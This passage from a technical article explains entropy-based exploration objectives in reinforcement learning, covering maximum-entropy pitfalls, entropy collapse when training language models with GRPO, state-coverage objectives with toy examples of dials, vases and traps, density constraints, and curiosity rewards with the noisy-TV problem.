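where both sums run over all actions b. If two actions are worth 1 and 0, an agent with α = 1 takes the better one 73% of the time, and an agent with α = 0.2 takes it 99.3% of the time. If a state offers n actions that are all worth q, its soft value is q + α ln n. Ten equally good actions therefore make a state worth 2.3α more than one action of the same quality. The same is true of ten equally bad ones.

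### Exploration and robustness

The usual argument for the entropy term is that it stops an agent from settling on the first thing that works. In *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025) illustrate this with an agent that has to reach a goal behind a wall. It earns reward for getting closer, loses 200 for hitting the wall and gains 500 at the goal. They compared soft actor-critic with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which they ran without an entropy term. PPO learned to walk up to the wall, but its actions became less and less varied and it never found the way around. Soft actor-critic found the way around and scored 502 on average.

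The other argument for rewarding random actions is that it makes the agent more robust. The 2019 result on worst-case rewards supports this, and Eysenbach and Levine proved in 2021 that maximum-entropy training also solves certain control problems in which the agent has to cope with disturbances. But the best policy under disturbances may not be the best one without them.

### Two ways to reward randomness

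Soft actor-critic includes future entropy in the value of a state. Grytskyy and colleagues describe the agent as drawn, all else equal, to states where it can act as randomly as possible. Suppose a robot can choose between two corridors with the same task reward, one ending in a single door and the other in ten interchangeable doors. The second corridor has a higher value, and the difference grows if the choices continue. With α = 0.2 and γ = 0.99, a state where the agent can forever pick among four pointless actions has a soft value of about 28.

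PPO is a policy-gradient method. These methods adjust the policy directly, raising the probability of actions that turned out better than the agent's average in that state. The difference from the average is called the action's advantage. Developers often add an entropy bonus to these methods, but they usually leave it out of the estimates of future reward, which include only the task reward. The bonus makes the policy more random in the states the agent has visited. An agent trained this way may act too randomly in those states, but it has no reason to seek out states that allow more randomness, such as the corridor with ten doors.

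### A bad state that accepts any action

Zhang and colleagues use a toy example to show the effect future entropy can have. An agent picks a number between −1 and 1. A negative number takes it to a good state, and any other number takes it to a bad one. It then picks a second number. In the good state, a number between −0.1 and 0.1 earns a reward of 1, and any other number earns −20. In the bad state, every number earns −1. An ordinary agent goes to the good state and picks a number near zero.

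Because the actions are continuous, the sum in the soft value becomes an integral. With α = 1, discounting by 0.99 gives

good: 0.99 × ln(0.2 e¹ + 1.8 e⁻²⁰) = −0.603

bad: 0.99 × ln(2 e⁻¹) = −0.304

The bad state has the higher soft value because the agent can use the whole range there, but must keep to a tenth of it in the good state. The larger range adds ln 10 = 2.30 to the soft value, slightly more than the difference of 2 in reward.

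Under the exponential policy, the agent chooses the bad state 57% of the time. In practice soft actor-critic did worse, because it draws its actions from a single bell curve, which it centered in the middle of the range that leads to the bad state. Almost every run ended in a loss. PPO learned to go to the good state. A local entropy bonus would have done much less damage. The values of the two states would then be about 0.99 and −0.99, so the agent would choose the good one 88% of the time even with α = 1.

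In this example, the agent stops preferring the bad state when the temperature α is below about 0.87, but lowering the temperature doesn't always fix the problem. With α = 0.2, the agent still prefers the bad state if it loses less than 0.46 in reward by going there. More training doesn't help, because preferring the bad state is the correct solution to the objective.

Zhang and colleagues generalize the example in a theorem. For any state in a decision process with continuous actions, and any distribution over the actions there, one can add new states that make this distribution the optimal maximum-entropy policy in that state without changing the optimal policy anywhere else. The construction puts an added state in front of each state the agent could go to next. Some actions in the added state lead on to the original state, and the rest lead to a dead end. The sizes of these two sets of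 actions and the reward at the dead end determine the added state's soft value, so a designer can make any destination as attractive as desired to the maximum-entropy agent. An agent that ignores entropy avoids the dead ends, and a small reward offsets the delay, so its best policy stays the same. If one adds these states everywhere, the maximum-entropy agent can end up with the return of the worst policy in the original process.

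The theorem shows that no temperature is safe in every environment. But the waiting rooms have to be tuned to a particular temperature, and the theorem does not show how often real tasks have this structure.

### Vehicles, quadrotors and other control tasks

Some real tasks resemble the toy example. A quadrotor close to losing control has few actions that will save it, and once it is falling, all its actions are about equally useless. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, soft actor-critic learned to follow a path when it controlled only thrust and pitch, but failed when it had to set the speeds of all four rotors, where PPO succeeded. PPO also did better at steering a fast vehicle along a track and at controlling a four-legged robot. Soft actor-critic did better at getting around the wall, balancing a two-link arm and making a one-legged robot hop.

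A second set of value estimates, the plain values, was trained without future entropy. In one state where the vehicle was about to leave the track, the soft values favored driving on, while the plain values favored braking and steering back, as PPO did. In a variant called AdaEnt, the agent compares the two estimates in each state and uses the plain one where they differ too much. It still gets a bonus for randomness in the current state, so AdaEnt in effect switches from the first design to the second where future entropy would mislead the agent. AdaEnt was also applied to soft Q-learning, another maximum-entropy algorithm.

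| Algorithm | Vehicle | Quadrotor | Hopping robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic, α = 0.2 | −2004 ± 868 | −475 ± 245 | 3484 ± 324 |
| Soft actor-critic, automatic α | −1552 ± 637 | −667 ± 233 | 2572 ± 901 |
| Soft actor-critic with AdaEnt | −1250 ± 725 | −248 ± 45 | 3285 ± 958 |
| Soft Q-learning | −2715 ± 453 | −6083 ± 1632 | 2998 ± 158 |
| Soft Q-learning with AdaEnt | −2078 ± 267 | −4499 ± 864 | 3116 ± 25 |

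Higher scores are better, and the ranges are standard deviations. The quadrotor results are the clearest evidence that future entropy was the problem, because AdaEnt halved the loss and made the results much more consistent. The vehicle scores point the same way but vary too much to support a firmer conclusion. Adjusting α automatically helped with the vehicle but hurt with the quadrotor, perhaps because it changes the temperature in all states at once. AdaEnt is a diagnostic rather than a practical fix, because comparing the two estimates properly becomes too hard when there are many possible actions.

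### Why language models lose their randomness

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the probability the model gives each possible next token. Developers often train models on math and coding problems whose answers a program can check. In GRPO, a common method for this, the model writes several answers to each problem. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes the tokens in better-than-average answers more likely and those in worse-than-average answers less likely.

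Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters in this way, without any entropy control. In every run, the average entropy per token fell toward zero. On average, 73% of the drop in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account, describes the same pattern in a search agent, whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps.

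For an idealized model with a separate parameter for every token in every context, Cui and colleagues derive the cause. Under one standard form of the policy-gradient update with step size η,

change in entropy ≈ −η × Cov( log π(a ∣ s), A(s, a) )

where A is the advantage. Entropy falls when the likely actions are also the good ones. Suppose a model gives one answer with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2, and a correct answer earns 1. If the likely answer is correct, the covariance is 0.22 and entropy falls. If the rare one is correct, the covariance is −0.22 and entropy rises, until that answer becomes the likely one. A pretrained model is usually right more often when it is confident, so the first case dominates. In a run with the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B, the covariance stayed positive throughout and was higher on easy problems. A few tokens contributed most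 of it. The top 0.02% averaged 5.65, against 0.003 for all tokens.

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, tested how good answers affect entropy in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Entropy was 0.015 after training only on tokens with advantages of zero or more, and 0.88 after training only on tokens with advantages of zero or less. Reinforcing success concentrates the policy on what it already does, while penalizing failure spreads probability over the alternatives.

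The training algorithm adds to the effect. PPO and GRPO use a safeguard called clipping, which ignores further changes to a token's probability once it has moved by more than a set ratio. With an upper limit of 1.2, a token with probability 0.8 can rise to 0.96 before clipping starts, but one with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) shows that clipping the increases lowers entropy and clipping the decreases raises it. When Jin and colleagues increased the upper limit to 1.28, entropy rose from 0.018 to 0.54, but average accuracy on math benchmarks fell from 45.0% to 44.0%.

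It is less clear whether losing entropy limits accuracy. Cui and colleagues found that accuracy R and entropy H closely followed R = −a exp(H) + b, with a and b fitted to each model. According to this formula, accuracy can't rise above b − a, which it reaches when entropy falls to zero. They note that the relation isn't universal, and Jin and colleagues found an exception. Jin's group added an entropy bonus whenever entropy fell below its level before training, and raised the bonus's weight for as long as entropy stayed too low. Their model improved while its entropy stayed around the starting level, reaching 34.0% accuracy on the AIME 2024 math competition, compared with 31.4% without the bonus.

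### An entropy bonus over 150,000 tokens

A language model has a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, but only a few make sense at any point, and entropy doesn't distinguish them from the rest. Suppose a model is certain of the next token and then moves 1% of the probability elsewhere. Moving it to one plausible alternative raises entropy by 0.056 nats. Spreading it evenly over the whole vocabulary raises entropy by 0.175 nats, so the bonus is about three times as large even though nearly all of that 1% goes to senseless tokens.

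Even a small chance of choosing an invalid token at each step adds up over a long answer. In *TRE*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out that if a fraction ε of the probability goes to invalid tokens at each step, an answer of T tokens stays coherent with probability (1 − ε)ᵀ. With ε = 0.001, this probability is 97% for 32 tokens, 60% for 512 and less than 2% for 4,096. *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the gradient of the entropy, where the misdirected pressure grows with answer length and vocabulary size.

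Huang and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with PPO under different limits on answer length. On Countdown, a task in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, a bonus weight of 0.01 lowered accuracy relative to plain PPO by 30.0 percentage points at a limit of 32 tokens and by 64.1 points at 512 tokens, where plain PPO scored 64.12%. Weights of 0.001 and 0.0001 helped at 32 tokens, but neither helped at 512. On the MATH dataset of competition problems, every weight did harm once the limit reached 4,096 tokens.

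Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, gives a bound on how far a trained policy can fall short of the best one. The entropy bonus adds a term to it of

α × ( T ln N − ln K )

where N is the size of the vocabulary, T the maximum length and K the number of optimal answers. For a weight of 0.002, 3,072 tokens and a single correct answer, the term is about 73. If a correct answer earns 1, the bound then guarantees nothing. This doesn't prove that the bonus does harm, and the bound concerns the design that counts future entropy, while the bonus Shen tested is the local kind. In a synthetic problem with 100,000 actions, though, the bonus helped when 10 or 15 of them were optimal and not when five or fewer were.

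The right weight is hard to find. Cui and colleagues found that weights of 0.0001 and 0.001 hardly affected entropy, while 0.01 made it explode. A weight of 0.005 kept entropy steady but didn't improve accuracy. In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, however, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) used 0.005 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and entropy exploded by step 40. The model's first-token probabilities were almost uniform over the vocabulary, and its answers were mostly meaningless.

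Answering correctly was a better policy than pure noise under that objective. Jiang and colleagues average the bonus over the tokens of an answer, so a completely random answer earns at most 0.005 × 11.9 = 0.06, compared with 1 for a correct answer. The explosion therefore looks like a failure of the learning process. The way GRPO and its variants compute advantages probably contributed. If all the answers in a group are wrong, every advantage is zero and only the bonus still changes the policy. More noise then produces more wrong answers, so the reward for correctness does even less to counteract the bonus.

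### Targeted variants

One remedy is to reward randomness only among plausible tokens. Huang and colleagues compute entropy over the two most likely tokens, or over the smallest set holding 99% of the probability, and report better results than with plain PPO or the ordinary bonus. Shen's method, AEnt, leaves the least likely quarter or third of the vocabulary out of the entropy calculation and adjusts the bonus's weight to keep entropy within a set range. Averaged over six math benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 45.0% with GRPO, 45.2% with an ordinary bonus and 46.8% with AEnt. For a distilled DeepSeek model of the same size, the scores were 61.6%, 62.5% and 64.4%.

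Jiang and colleagues also restrict the positions at which the bonus applies. Most tokens complete a phrase, but a few, such as "Then" or "Once" at the start of a step, determine the direction of the argument. Their method, SIREN, rewards entropy only at the most uncertain positions and pulls it toward its initial level instead of maximizing it. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, likewise concludes that developers should regulate entropy token by token. *Group Entropy-Controlled Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a coarser method for training on mixed tasks, which need different amounts of randomness. It weakens the reinforcement of good answers in groups with low entropy and the penalty on bad answers in groups with high entropy, and it reports consistent gains over GRPO on 13 benchmarks.

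Other methods drop the bonus and limit the updates that reduce entropy. Cui and colleagues' Clip-Cov skips the update for a few randomly chosen tokens with high covariance, and their KL-Cov penalizes large changes to the tokens with the highest covariance. Jin and colleagues instead give tokens with positive advantages less weight when entropy is too low. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) warns against a similar-looking method that adds entropy to the advantage. Adding entropy there strengthens learning on uncertain tokens, which can make their entropy change faster, and it often fails to prevent the collapse.

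Three of these papers report average accuracy on math benchmarks, in percent. They use different benchmarks and settings, so only the figures within a column are comparable:

| Method | Cui and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Jiang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Jin and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No entropy control | 38.6 | 44.2 | 45.0 |
| Ordinary bonus | – | 44.5 | – |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 43.0 | 45.0 |
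| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 44.5 | 43.5 |
| SIREN | – | 46.1 | – |
| Lower weight on positive advantages | – | – | 45.7 |

In each column, a method proposed by that paper ranks first. Clip-Cov and KL-Cov gained about two points in tests by Cui and colleagues, who proposed them, and little or nothing in the other two papers' tests. Cui and colleagues found larger gains with a 32-billion-parameter model, where KL-Cov raised the score from 45.8% to 52.2%. No other paper in the table tested a model of that size.

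The benefit is clearer when a model gets many attempts. In Jin and colleagues' tests, Clip-Cov left average accuracy unchanged but raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer in 64 attempts from 71.3% to 75.8%. One would expect this from a method that preserves variety. Calibration also worsens when entropy collapses. After training, the model was more confident in both its correct and incorrect answers, and the difference in confidence between them was smaller. A positive entropy bonus reduced this effect and a negative one made it worse.

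Long runs can still fail in other ways. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov scored 60.8% on the MATH500 benchmark at step 3,600 and 0.2% at step 4,000. Its answers had grown to the maximum length, and almost none contained a final result in the required format. Because nearly every answer failed, training had little signal to recover from. In the same experiments, the GTPO method drove entropy close to zero early on and still reached 71.0%.

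## Rewarding even coverage of states

Exploring by random actions alone is slow. A robot that picks a random direction at every step typically needs about 10,000 steps to get 100 steps away from where it started. State-entropy objectives instead reward an agent for spreading its time evenly over all states. The resulting behavior depends on how states are defined, and the objective doesn't distinguish harmless states from harmful ones.

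### Counting visits

The frozen-reward method of Hazan and colleagues must estimate how often the current mixture of policies visits each state. The simplest way is to run the mixture many times and count. When the environment's rules are unknown, the algorithm that finds the next policy keeps a table of where each action has led. It treats a state as known once the agent has tried every action there often enough, and it gives all other states the maximum reward. The resulting policy either does well on the frozen reward or soon reaches an unknown state, which provides new data for the table. This procedure is provably efficient, but the bound on the number of runs grows with the cube of the number of states.

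Hazan and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks. They divided the two-dimensional states of a car in a valley and a swinging pendulum into grids of 90 and 64 cells. For the third task, a four-legged robot called Ant with a 29-dimensional state, they kept the x and y position and used a random projection to reduce the other 27 dimensions to five. Dividing position into a 16 × 16 grid and each of the five dimensions into 15 intervals gave about 194 million cells. Each estimate of the distribution used 100,000 steps, so at least 99.9% of the cells were empty. The robot still reached more distinct positions as the mixture grew.

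Count bonuses have a similar effect and take less computation. Under the 1/√N bonus, 100 visits to one state earn 18.6 in total, while ten visits to each of ten states earn 50.2, so the agent does best by spreading its visits evenly. But the visit counts even out over training as a whole. By the end, the bonus is small everywhere, and the final policy may cover few states.

Counting fails when states never repeat exactly, as with camera images. In 2016, Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with a pseudo-count, which comes from a model that predicts observations. Let ρ be the probability the model gives an observation, and ρ′ the probability it gives the same observation after seeing it once more. The pseudo-count is

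N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

A familiar observation barely changes the model, so ρ′ is close to ρ and the pseudo-count is large. Viteri and colleagues use a simple model that has four possible observations and starts each count at one. If the model has seen six observations, one of them red, then ρ = 2/10 and ρ′ = 3/11 for red, so the pseudo-count of red is 2.

### Distances instead of counts

In continuous spaces, the usual substitutes for counts are prediction errors and estimates of state entropy, according to *Explore Beyond the Boundary Using Entropic Information* (2026). The entropy estimates often rely on nearest neighbors. Suppose the agent has recorded M states, and the k-th closest of them to s is at distance R. A ball of radius R around s then contains about k/M of the visits. In D dimensions its volume is proportional to Rᴰ, so the density of visits at s is roughly proportional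 to k/(M Rᴰ), and

−ln d(s) ≈ D ln R + constant.

A state far from everything the agent has seen therefore earns a large reward. RE3, a method from 2021, gives a reward of ln(1 + R), where adding one keeps the reward finite when two states coincide. It measures distances between the outputs of a neural network with fixed random weights, so it doesn't have to train another model. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) describes other methods that use a learned network.

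Later work makes state visits easier to estimate. *Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Barakat, Fatkhullin and He, 2023) approximates the occupancy distribution by a weighted sum of functions chosen in advance. The method needs a number of samples proportional to 1/ε⁴ to find a policy where the slope of the objective is within ε of zero, apart from an approximation error that more data doesn't remove. *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts* (Kulkarni, 2026) replaces repeated runs with an eigenvector calculation. In deterministic grid worlds, its policies explored about as well as those from methods that use repeated runs.

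An agent often cannot cover all states perfectly evenly. Lin and colleagues tested their algorithms in a maze of four rooms with 104 free cells. Each run starts in a corner and lasts 40 steps, and the objective adds up the entropy of the agent's position at each step. The best possible total is about 160 nats, compared with 186 if the agent could be anywhere with equal probability at every step. This averages 4.0 nats per step, the entropy of an even spread over about 55 cells. Given 50,000 runs, an algorithm that reuses old runs had a smaller average shortfall during training than five versions of an algorithm that collects fresh runs for every update.

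### Nine positions and a dial

Suppose an agent can move freely among ten places. Nine are ordinary positions, and the tenth has a dial with 1,000 settings, which the agent can turn as it likes. Each setting counts as a separate state because the agent observes something different at each one. The world has 1,009 states, so an agent that covers them evenly spends about 99.1% of its time at the dial.

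The entropy splits into two parts. If the agent spends a share q of its time at the dial and uses all settings equally, then

H(d) = H(places) + q ln 1,000.

If the agent spends a tenth of its time in each place, it gets 2.30 nats from the places and 0.69 from the dial, for a total of 2.99. If it covers all states evenly, it gets 6.92. The agent gives up almost all its variety of places because the dial contributes 6.9 nats multiplied by the fraction of time spent there.

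Someone who describes the same world differently gets a different optimal policy:

| Description of the world | States | Time at the dial |
|---|---|---|
| Dial setting left out | 10 | 10% |
| Dial high or low | 11 | 18% |
| Dial in 10 bins | 19 | 53% |
| All 1,000 settings | 1,009 | 99.1% |
| All 1,000 settings, and 1,000 cells in each ordinary position | 10,000 | 10% |

Continuous quantities have the same problem even without bins. An agent that covers speeds from 0 to 10 evenly spends half its time below a speed of 5. If the state contains the square of the speed instead, an agent that covers it evenly spends only a quarter of its time below a speed of 5, although the two descriptions carry the same information.

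For Hazan and colleagues' Ant robot, the 256 position cells can contribute at most 5.5 nats of entropy, while the five compressed numbers, which mostly describe posture and motion, can contribute up to 13.5. The robot can therefore gain much of the available entropy by waving its legs on the spot, without exploring the floor. Hazan and colleagues reduced this problem by giving position two coordinates of its own and compressing everything else, which relied on knowing that position matters.

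With learned features, this choice depends on how the network is trained. With random features, a change that affects many pixels usually counts as a large distance, so a flashing screen can outweigh a missing key. One common remedy is to train the network to predict the agent's action from two successive observations. The learned features then tend to leave out a screen that flickers by itself, since it doesn't help identify the action. They must still represent the dial, because the change in its setting shows how the agent turned it.

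With several agents, the designer must also choose whose states to count. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards* distinguishes the entropy of each agent's own observations from the entropy of the team's joint observations. If two robots always move together between two rooms and spend equal time in each, each robot has the maximum entropy of 1 bit, but the team has only 1 of a possible 2 bits because the robots are never in different rooms.

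### Broken vases and traps

The frozen reward for entropy, −ln d(s), depends only on how rarely the agent visits s. Broken, wasteful and dangerous states therefore give as much reward as any other states visited equally often, and they give the most while the agent still avoids them.

Suppose an agent moves freely among ten rooms and can irreversibly break a vase from any of them. Each room counts as two states, one with the vase intact and one with it broken, so breaking the vase gives the agent ten new states. Under the discounted objective with γ = 0.99, the best policy splits its weighted time equally between having the vase intact and having it broken. An agent that sees only the current state does this by breaking the vase with about 1% probability at each step until it breaks.

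If a pit that the agent can't leave replaces the vase, the best policy still spends 1/11 of the weighted time there, because the pit is one of 11 states. It jumps in with a probability of about 0.1% per step, so it eventually ends up in the pit. The agent is more cautious than with the vase only because the pit ends its visits to other states. If the objective is instead the entropy of long-run average visits, even a tiny chance of jumping leads to a score of zero, so the agent stays out. Under this objective, breaking the vase doesn't change the score, since the agent can cover ten rooms evenly either way.

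Coverage can also conflict with learning. Viteri and colleagues analyze an agent that chooses between a test and a random move, each of which leads to one of two states that the agent can never leave. The state reached by the test reveals an unknown fact about the environment, while the random move leads to either state with equal probability. In a given environment, the test always leads to the same state, so its state entropy is 0.33 nats at γ = 0.9, compared with 0.95 for the random move. They prove that every optimal policy chooses the random move for every discount factor between 0 and 1. The random move's higher entropy appears only in the average over many runs, because each run visits just two states with either option.

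The second example gives a similar result for count bonuses. An agent can inspect a machine to learn whether its alarm will ever ring, but doing so permanently turns off a colorful random display. With the pseudo-count bonus and at least 64 steps, every optimal policy skips the inspection. After inspecting, the agent would see almost nothing but zeros, while the display, if left on, keeps producing less frequent observations, which receive a larger bonus.

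### Entropy over groups

A designer who knows that the dial is unimportant can place all its settings in one group and reward the entropy of the groups:

F(d) = −Σ d(g) ln d(g)

where d(g) is the total time spent in group g. With ten groups, one for each place, the best policy spends 10% of its time at the dial. Every setting then pays the same, so the agent has no reason to turn the dial and will miss a setting that opens a safe. A compromise is to add the entropy within each group with a small weight w, which makes the dial's share proportional to 1,000ʷ. With w = 0.1, the agent spends 18% of its time there.

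Lin and colleagues include group entropy among the objectives their theory covers, but the proof assumes that each group is much smaller than the whole state space. The dial has 1,000 of the 1,009 states, so it violates this assumption.

Grouping states can also remove the incentive to break the vase, if each room counts as one state whether or not the vase is broken. The agent then has no reason to protect the vase either, and may break it if it is in the way.

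### Limits on unsafe states

A designer can also cap the time an agent spends in certain states. In *Density Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Qin, Chen and Fan (2021) maximize a task reward while keeping the density of visits to each state between a lower and an upper limit. One of their examples caps the number of electric vehicles at each charging station. The algorithm subtracts a penalty for each state from the reward and raises that penalty while visits exceed the upper limit. An ordinary cost constraint can limit visits to one state, but Qin and colleagues point out that limiting every state this way would require a separate cost and value function for each.

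A penalty can also limit how often an agent rewarded for even coverage visits a dangerous state. Suppose one of ten rooms is dangerous and the agent should spend at most 1% of its time there. If it spends a share q of its time in that room and divides the rest evenly among the other nine, entropy rises with q at a rate of ln[(1 − q)/(9q)], which is 2.4 nats at q = 0.01. A penalty of 2.4 per visit therefore holds the agent at the limit.

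A quadratic penalty is simpler because it needs no price to be learned. Lin and colleagues write it as

−λ Σ ( [d(s) − u(s)]₊² + [ℓ(s) − d(s)]₊² )

where ℓ(s) and u(s) are the limits and [x]₊ is x if positive and zero otherwise. This penalty is almost zero just above the limit, so the agent always goes over. In the example with ten rooms, λ = 85 leaves it in the dangerous room 2% of the time, twice the limit, and getting down to 1.1% takes a λ of about 1,150. If the limit is zero and λ is 1,000, the agent still spends 0.2% of its time there. Entropy rises infinitely steeply from zero, so no finite penalty of this kind keeps the agent out completely. Removing the actions that lead into the room would.

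Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, tested a quadratic penalty on entropy maximization with safety constraints. They compared it with a method that adjusts a price during training, and measured how often late versions of the policy stayed within 0.01 of the limit:

| Task | Quadratic penalty | Adjusted price |
|---|---|---|
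| Grid world with a safety limit | 92.4% | 51.0% |
| Cart that swings up a pole within a limited track | 94.5% | 53.3% |

The adjusted price made the policy swing back and forth across the limit. On the cart task, 86% of late policies trained with the penalty kept the pole up for more than 60 steps, compared with 42% of those trained with the adjusted price. In the grid world, raising the penalty weight from 0.005 to 100 mainly slowed training, which took 10,000 rounds instead of 2,200.

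Unlike most results for these objectives, Wolf and colleagues' guarantee applies to the final policy rather than to a mixture. Their bound on the number of runs needed to reach error ε is proportional to 1/ε⁶, so halving the error multiplies it by 64, although they expect the number actually needed to be lower. The guarantee does not cover the policies the agent follows while learning, which matters if a single visit to a state does permanent damage.

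### Coverage relative to a target

Instead of covering all states evenly, an agent can try to match a target distribution Q by minimizing D(d ‖ Q). For the dial, Q could give 10% to each place and divide the dial's share among its settings. Expanding the logarithm shows what this objective rewards:

−D(d ‖ Q) = H(d) + Σ d(s) ln Q(s)

This target-matching objective is state entropy plus a fixed reward of ln Q(s), where Q(s) is the target share of visits to state s. Giving a harmful state a target share of one in a million therefore imposes a penalty of 13.8 nats on each visit. Choosing the target shares requires as much knowledge as writing an ordinary table of rewards and penalties. Lin and colleagues tested a heart-shaped target distribution of final positions on a nine-by-nine grid, and their algorithms gradually reproduced the shape. The researchers did not test group entropy or density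 penalties.

The direction of the divergence matters for safety. Hazan and colleagues also consider D(Q ‖ d), which penalizes an agent more severely for neglecting states in the target, and they used it with an even target in their experiments. If Q is zero for a harmful state, D(d ‖ Q) is infinite if the agent spends any time there. But D(Q ‖ d) has no term for that state, so visiting it only takes time away from other states, and the agent will pass through it if that is the shortest route.

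When nobody can write down a full target, existing behavior can be used instead. Wolf and colleagues maximized entropy while keeping D(d ‖ d_ref) below a budget, where d_ref came from an agent trained to reach the center of a small arena. With a larger budget, the new agent moved away from the center and covered the arena more evenly. But such a budget guards only loosely against rare dangers. If the reference agent spends one step in a million in a dangerous state, a budget of 0.1 nats allows the new agent to spend 1.2% of its time there.

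## Rewarding surprise and the noisy TV

A coverage objective needs a list of states or a measure of distance between them, and the agent's behavior depends on that choice. Another approach trains a model to predict what the agent will observe next and rewards the agent wherever the model is wrong. The errors shrink as the model learns, so familiar places stop giving reward and the agent moves on. But the agent can get stuck at anything the model can't predict, such as a television showing static. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

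### Three ways to reward prediction error

Schmidhuber (1991), in *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers*, proposed rewarding an agent for the errors of its world model, a network that predicts the next observation from the current one and the action. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, write this reward as

r = ‖ f(s, a) − s′ ‖

where f(s, a) is the prediction, s′ is what the agent then observes, and the bars denote the distance between them. Many later methods square the distance. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, note that the squared error corresponds to the surprise −log p(s′ ∣ s, a) when the model treats its errors as bell-shaped noise of a fixed width.

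With camera images, much of the error can come from details that don't matter. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, give the example of leaves moving in a breeze. They wanted the reward to cover things the agent controls and things that affect it, such as a car with another driver, but not the leaves. Their features, a list of numbers φ(s) for each observation s, come from a network trained to predict the agent's action, the remedy for flickering screens described earlier. A second network predicts the next features, and its error is the reward:

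r = (η/2) ‖ φ̂(s′) − φ(s′) ‖²

Here φ̂(s′) is the prediction and η sets the scale. These features can omit the leaves, but they may also omit the other car, since the agent can't immediately control it. The large-scale study lists this as a drawback.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, changed the prediction task itself. Their method, RND, uses a network f with fixed random weights and trains a second network f̂ to reproduce its output on the observations the agent has seen. The reward is

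r = ‖ f̂(s′) − f(s′) ‖²

The output of f has no meaning, but f̂ matches it better on observations similar to those f̂ was trained on, so a large error indicates novelty. The method is meant to ignore randomness in how the agent reached s′, because f always gives the same output for a given observation.

These rewards can work well. In the large-scale study, agents that used features learned by predicting actions outscored a random agent in 75% of 48 Atari games, though they never saw the score during training. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers reward players for reaching new things, so the score roughly tracks novelty. Their best agent, trained with RND added to the task reward, often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*.

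### Ignorance and noise

The expected squared error of any prediction has two parts:

E ‖ s′ − f(s, a) ‖² = ‖ E[s′] − f(s, a) ‖² + Var(s′)

The first is the squared distance between the prediction and the average outcome. It measures what the model has yet to learn, and more data can reduce it. The second is the variance of the outcomes, which measures noise and doesn't depend on the model.

Suppose heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, and an agent predicts each toss of a fair coin by the share of heads so far. The ignorance term then averages 0.25/n after n tosses, while the noise term stays at 0.25:

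| Tosses so far | Ignorance | Noise | Noise as a share of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.025 | 0.25 | 91% |
| 100 | 0.0025 | 0.25 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.00025 | 0.25 | 99.9% |

Suppose the agent can also examine an unfamiliar machine that always behaves the same way. The squared error is 1 at the first look and halves with every further look, so the machine gives a total reward of at most 2. The coin gives at least that much every eight tosses, forever. From the fourth look on, looking at the machine gives less reward than tossing the coin. More machines would delay the switch to the coin, but with any finite number of them the agent would still switch eventually.

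In the RND paper, Burda and colleagues list two other causes of error that more data may not remove. The model may be too simple or lack necessary information, or training may fail to find the best predictor. Either can trap an agent as noise does. A pseudorandom number generator follows a fixed rule, but its output is as unpredictable as a coin flip to a network that can't learn the rule.

RND stops giving a reward for the coin once f̂ has learned to match f on images of heads and tails. Static is harder because every frame is a new image, so the reward fades only if f̂ learns to match f on static in general.

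### A television with a remote control

Hou and colleagues distinguish noise that is present whatever the agent does from noise that the agent triggers, for example by pressing a button on a remote control. Pathak and colleagues tested the first kind by replacing 40% of the image with static in a 3D game where the agent had to find a vest 270 steps away. The agent with features trained to predict its actions still achieved a perfect score. A version that predicted pixels solved the task without the static but did much worse with it.

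Action-predicting features can't filter out a television that the agent controls, for the same reason that they must represent the dial with 1,000 settings. The network computes the features of each observation separately, so it couldn't detect a switch between two channels that had the same features. The features must therefore differ between channels, and if the button selects a channel at random, no model can predict the next features. If there are ten equally likely channels and each has its own feature, equal to 1 on that channel and 0 on the others, the expected squared error is at least 0.9.

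Burda and colleagues tested such a television in the large-scale study, using a maze of nine rooms with a single reward for reaching the farthest room. An agent without a curiosity bonus never found the goal, while agents with the bonus typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added the television and an action that changed its channel at random. Learning slowed drastically with both action-predicting and random features. In long runs, the agents sometimes still learned to reach the goal consistently. The task reward may have helped by giving them something else to pursue once they had found the goal.

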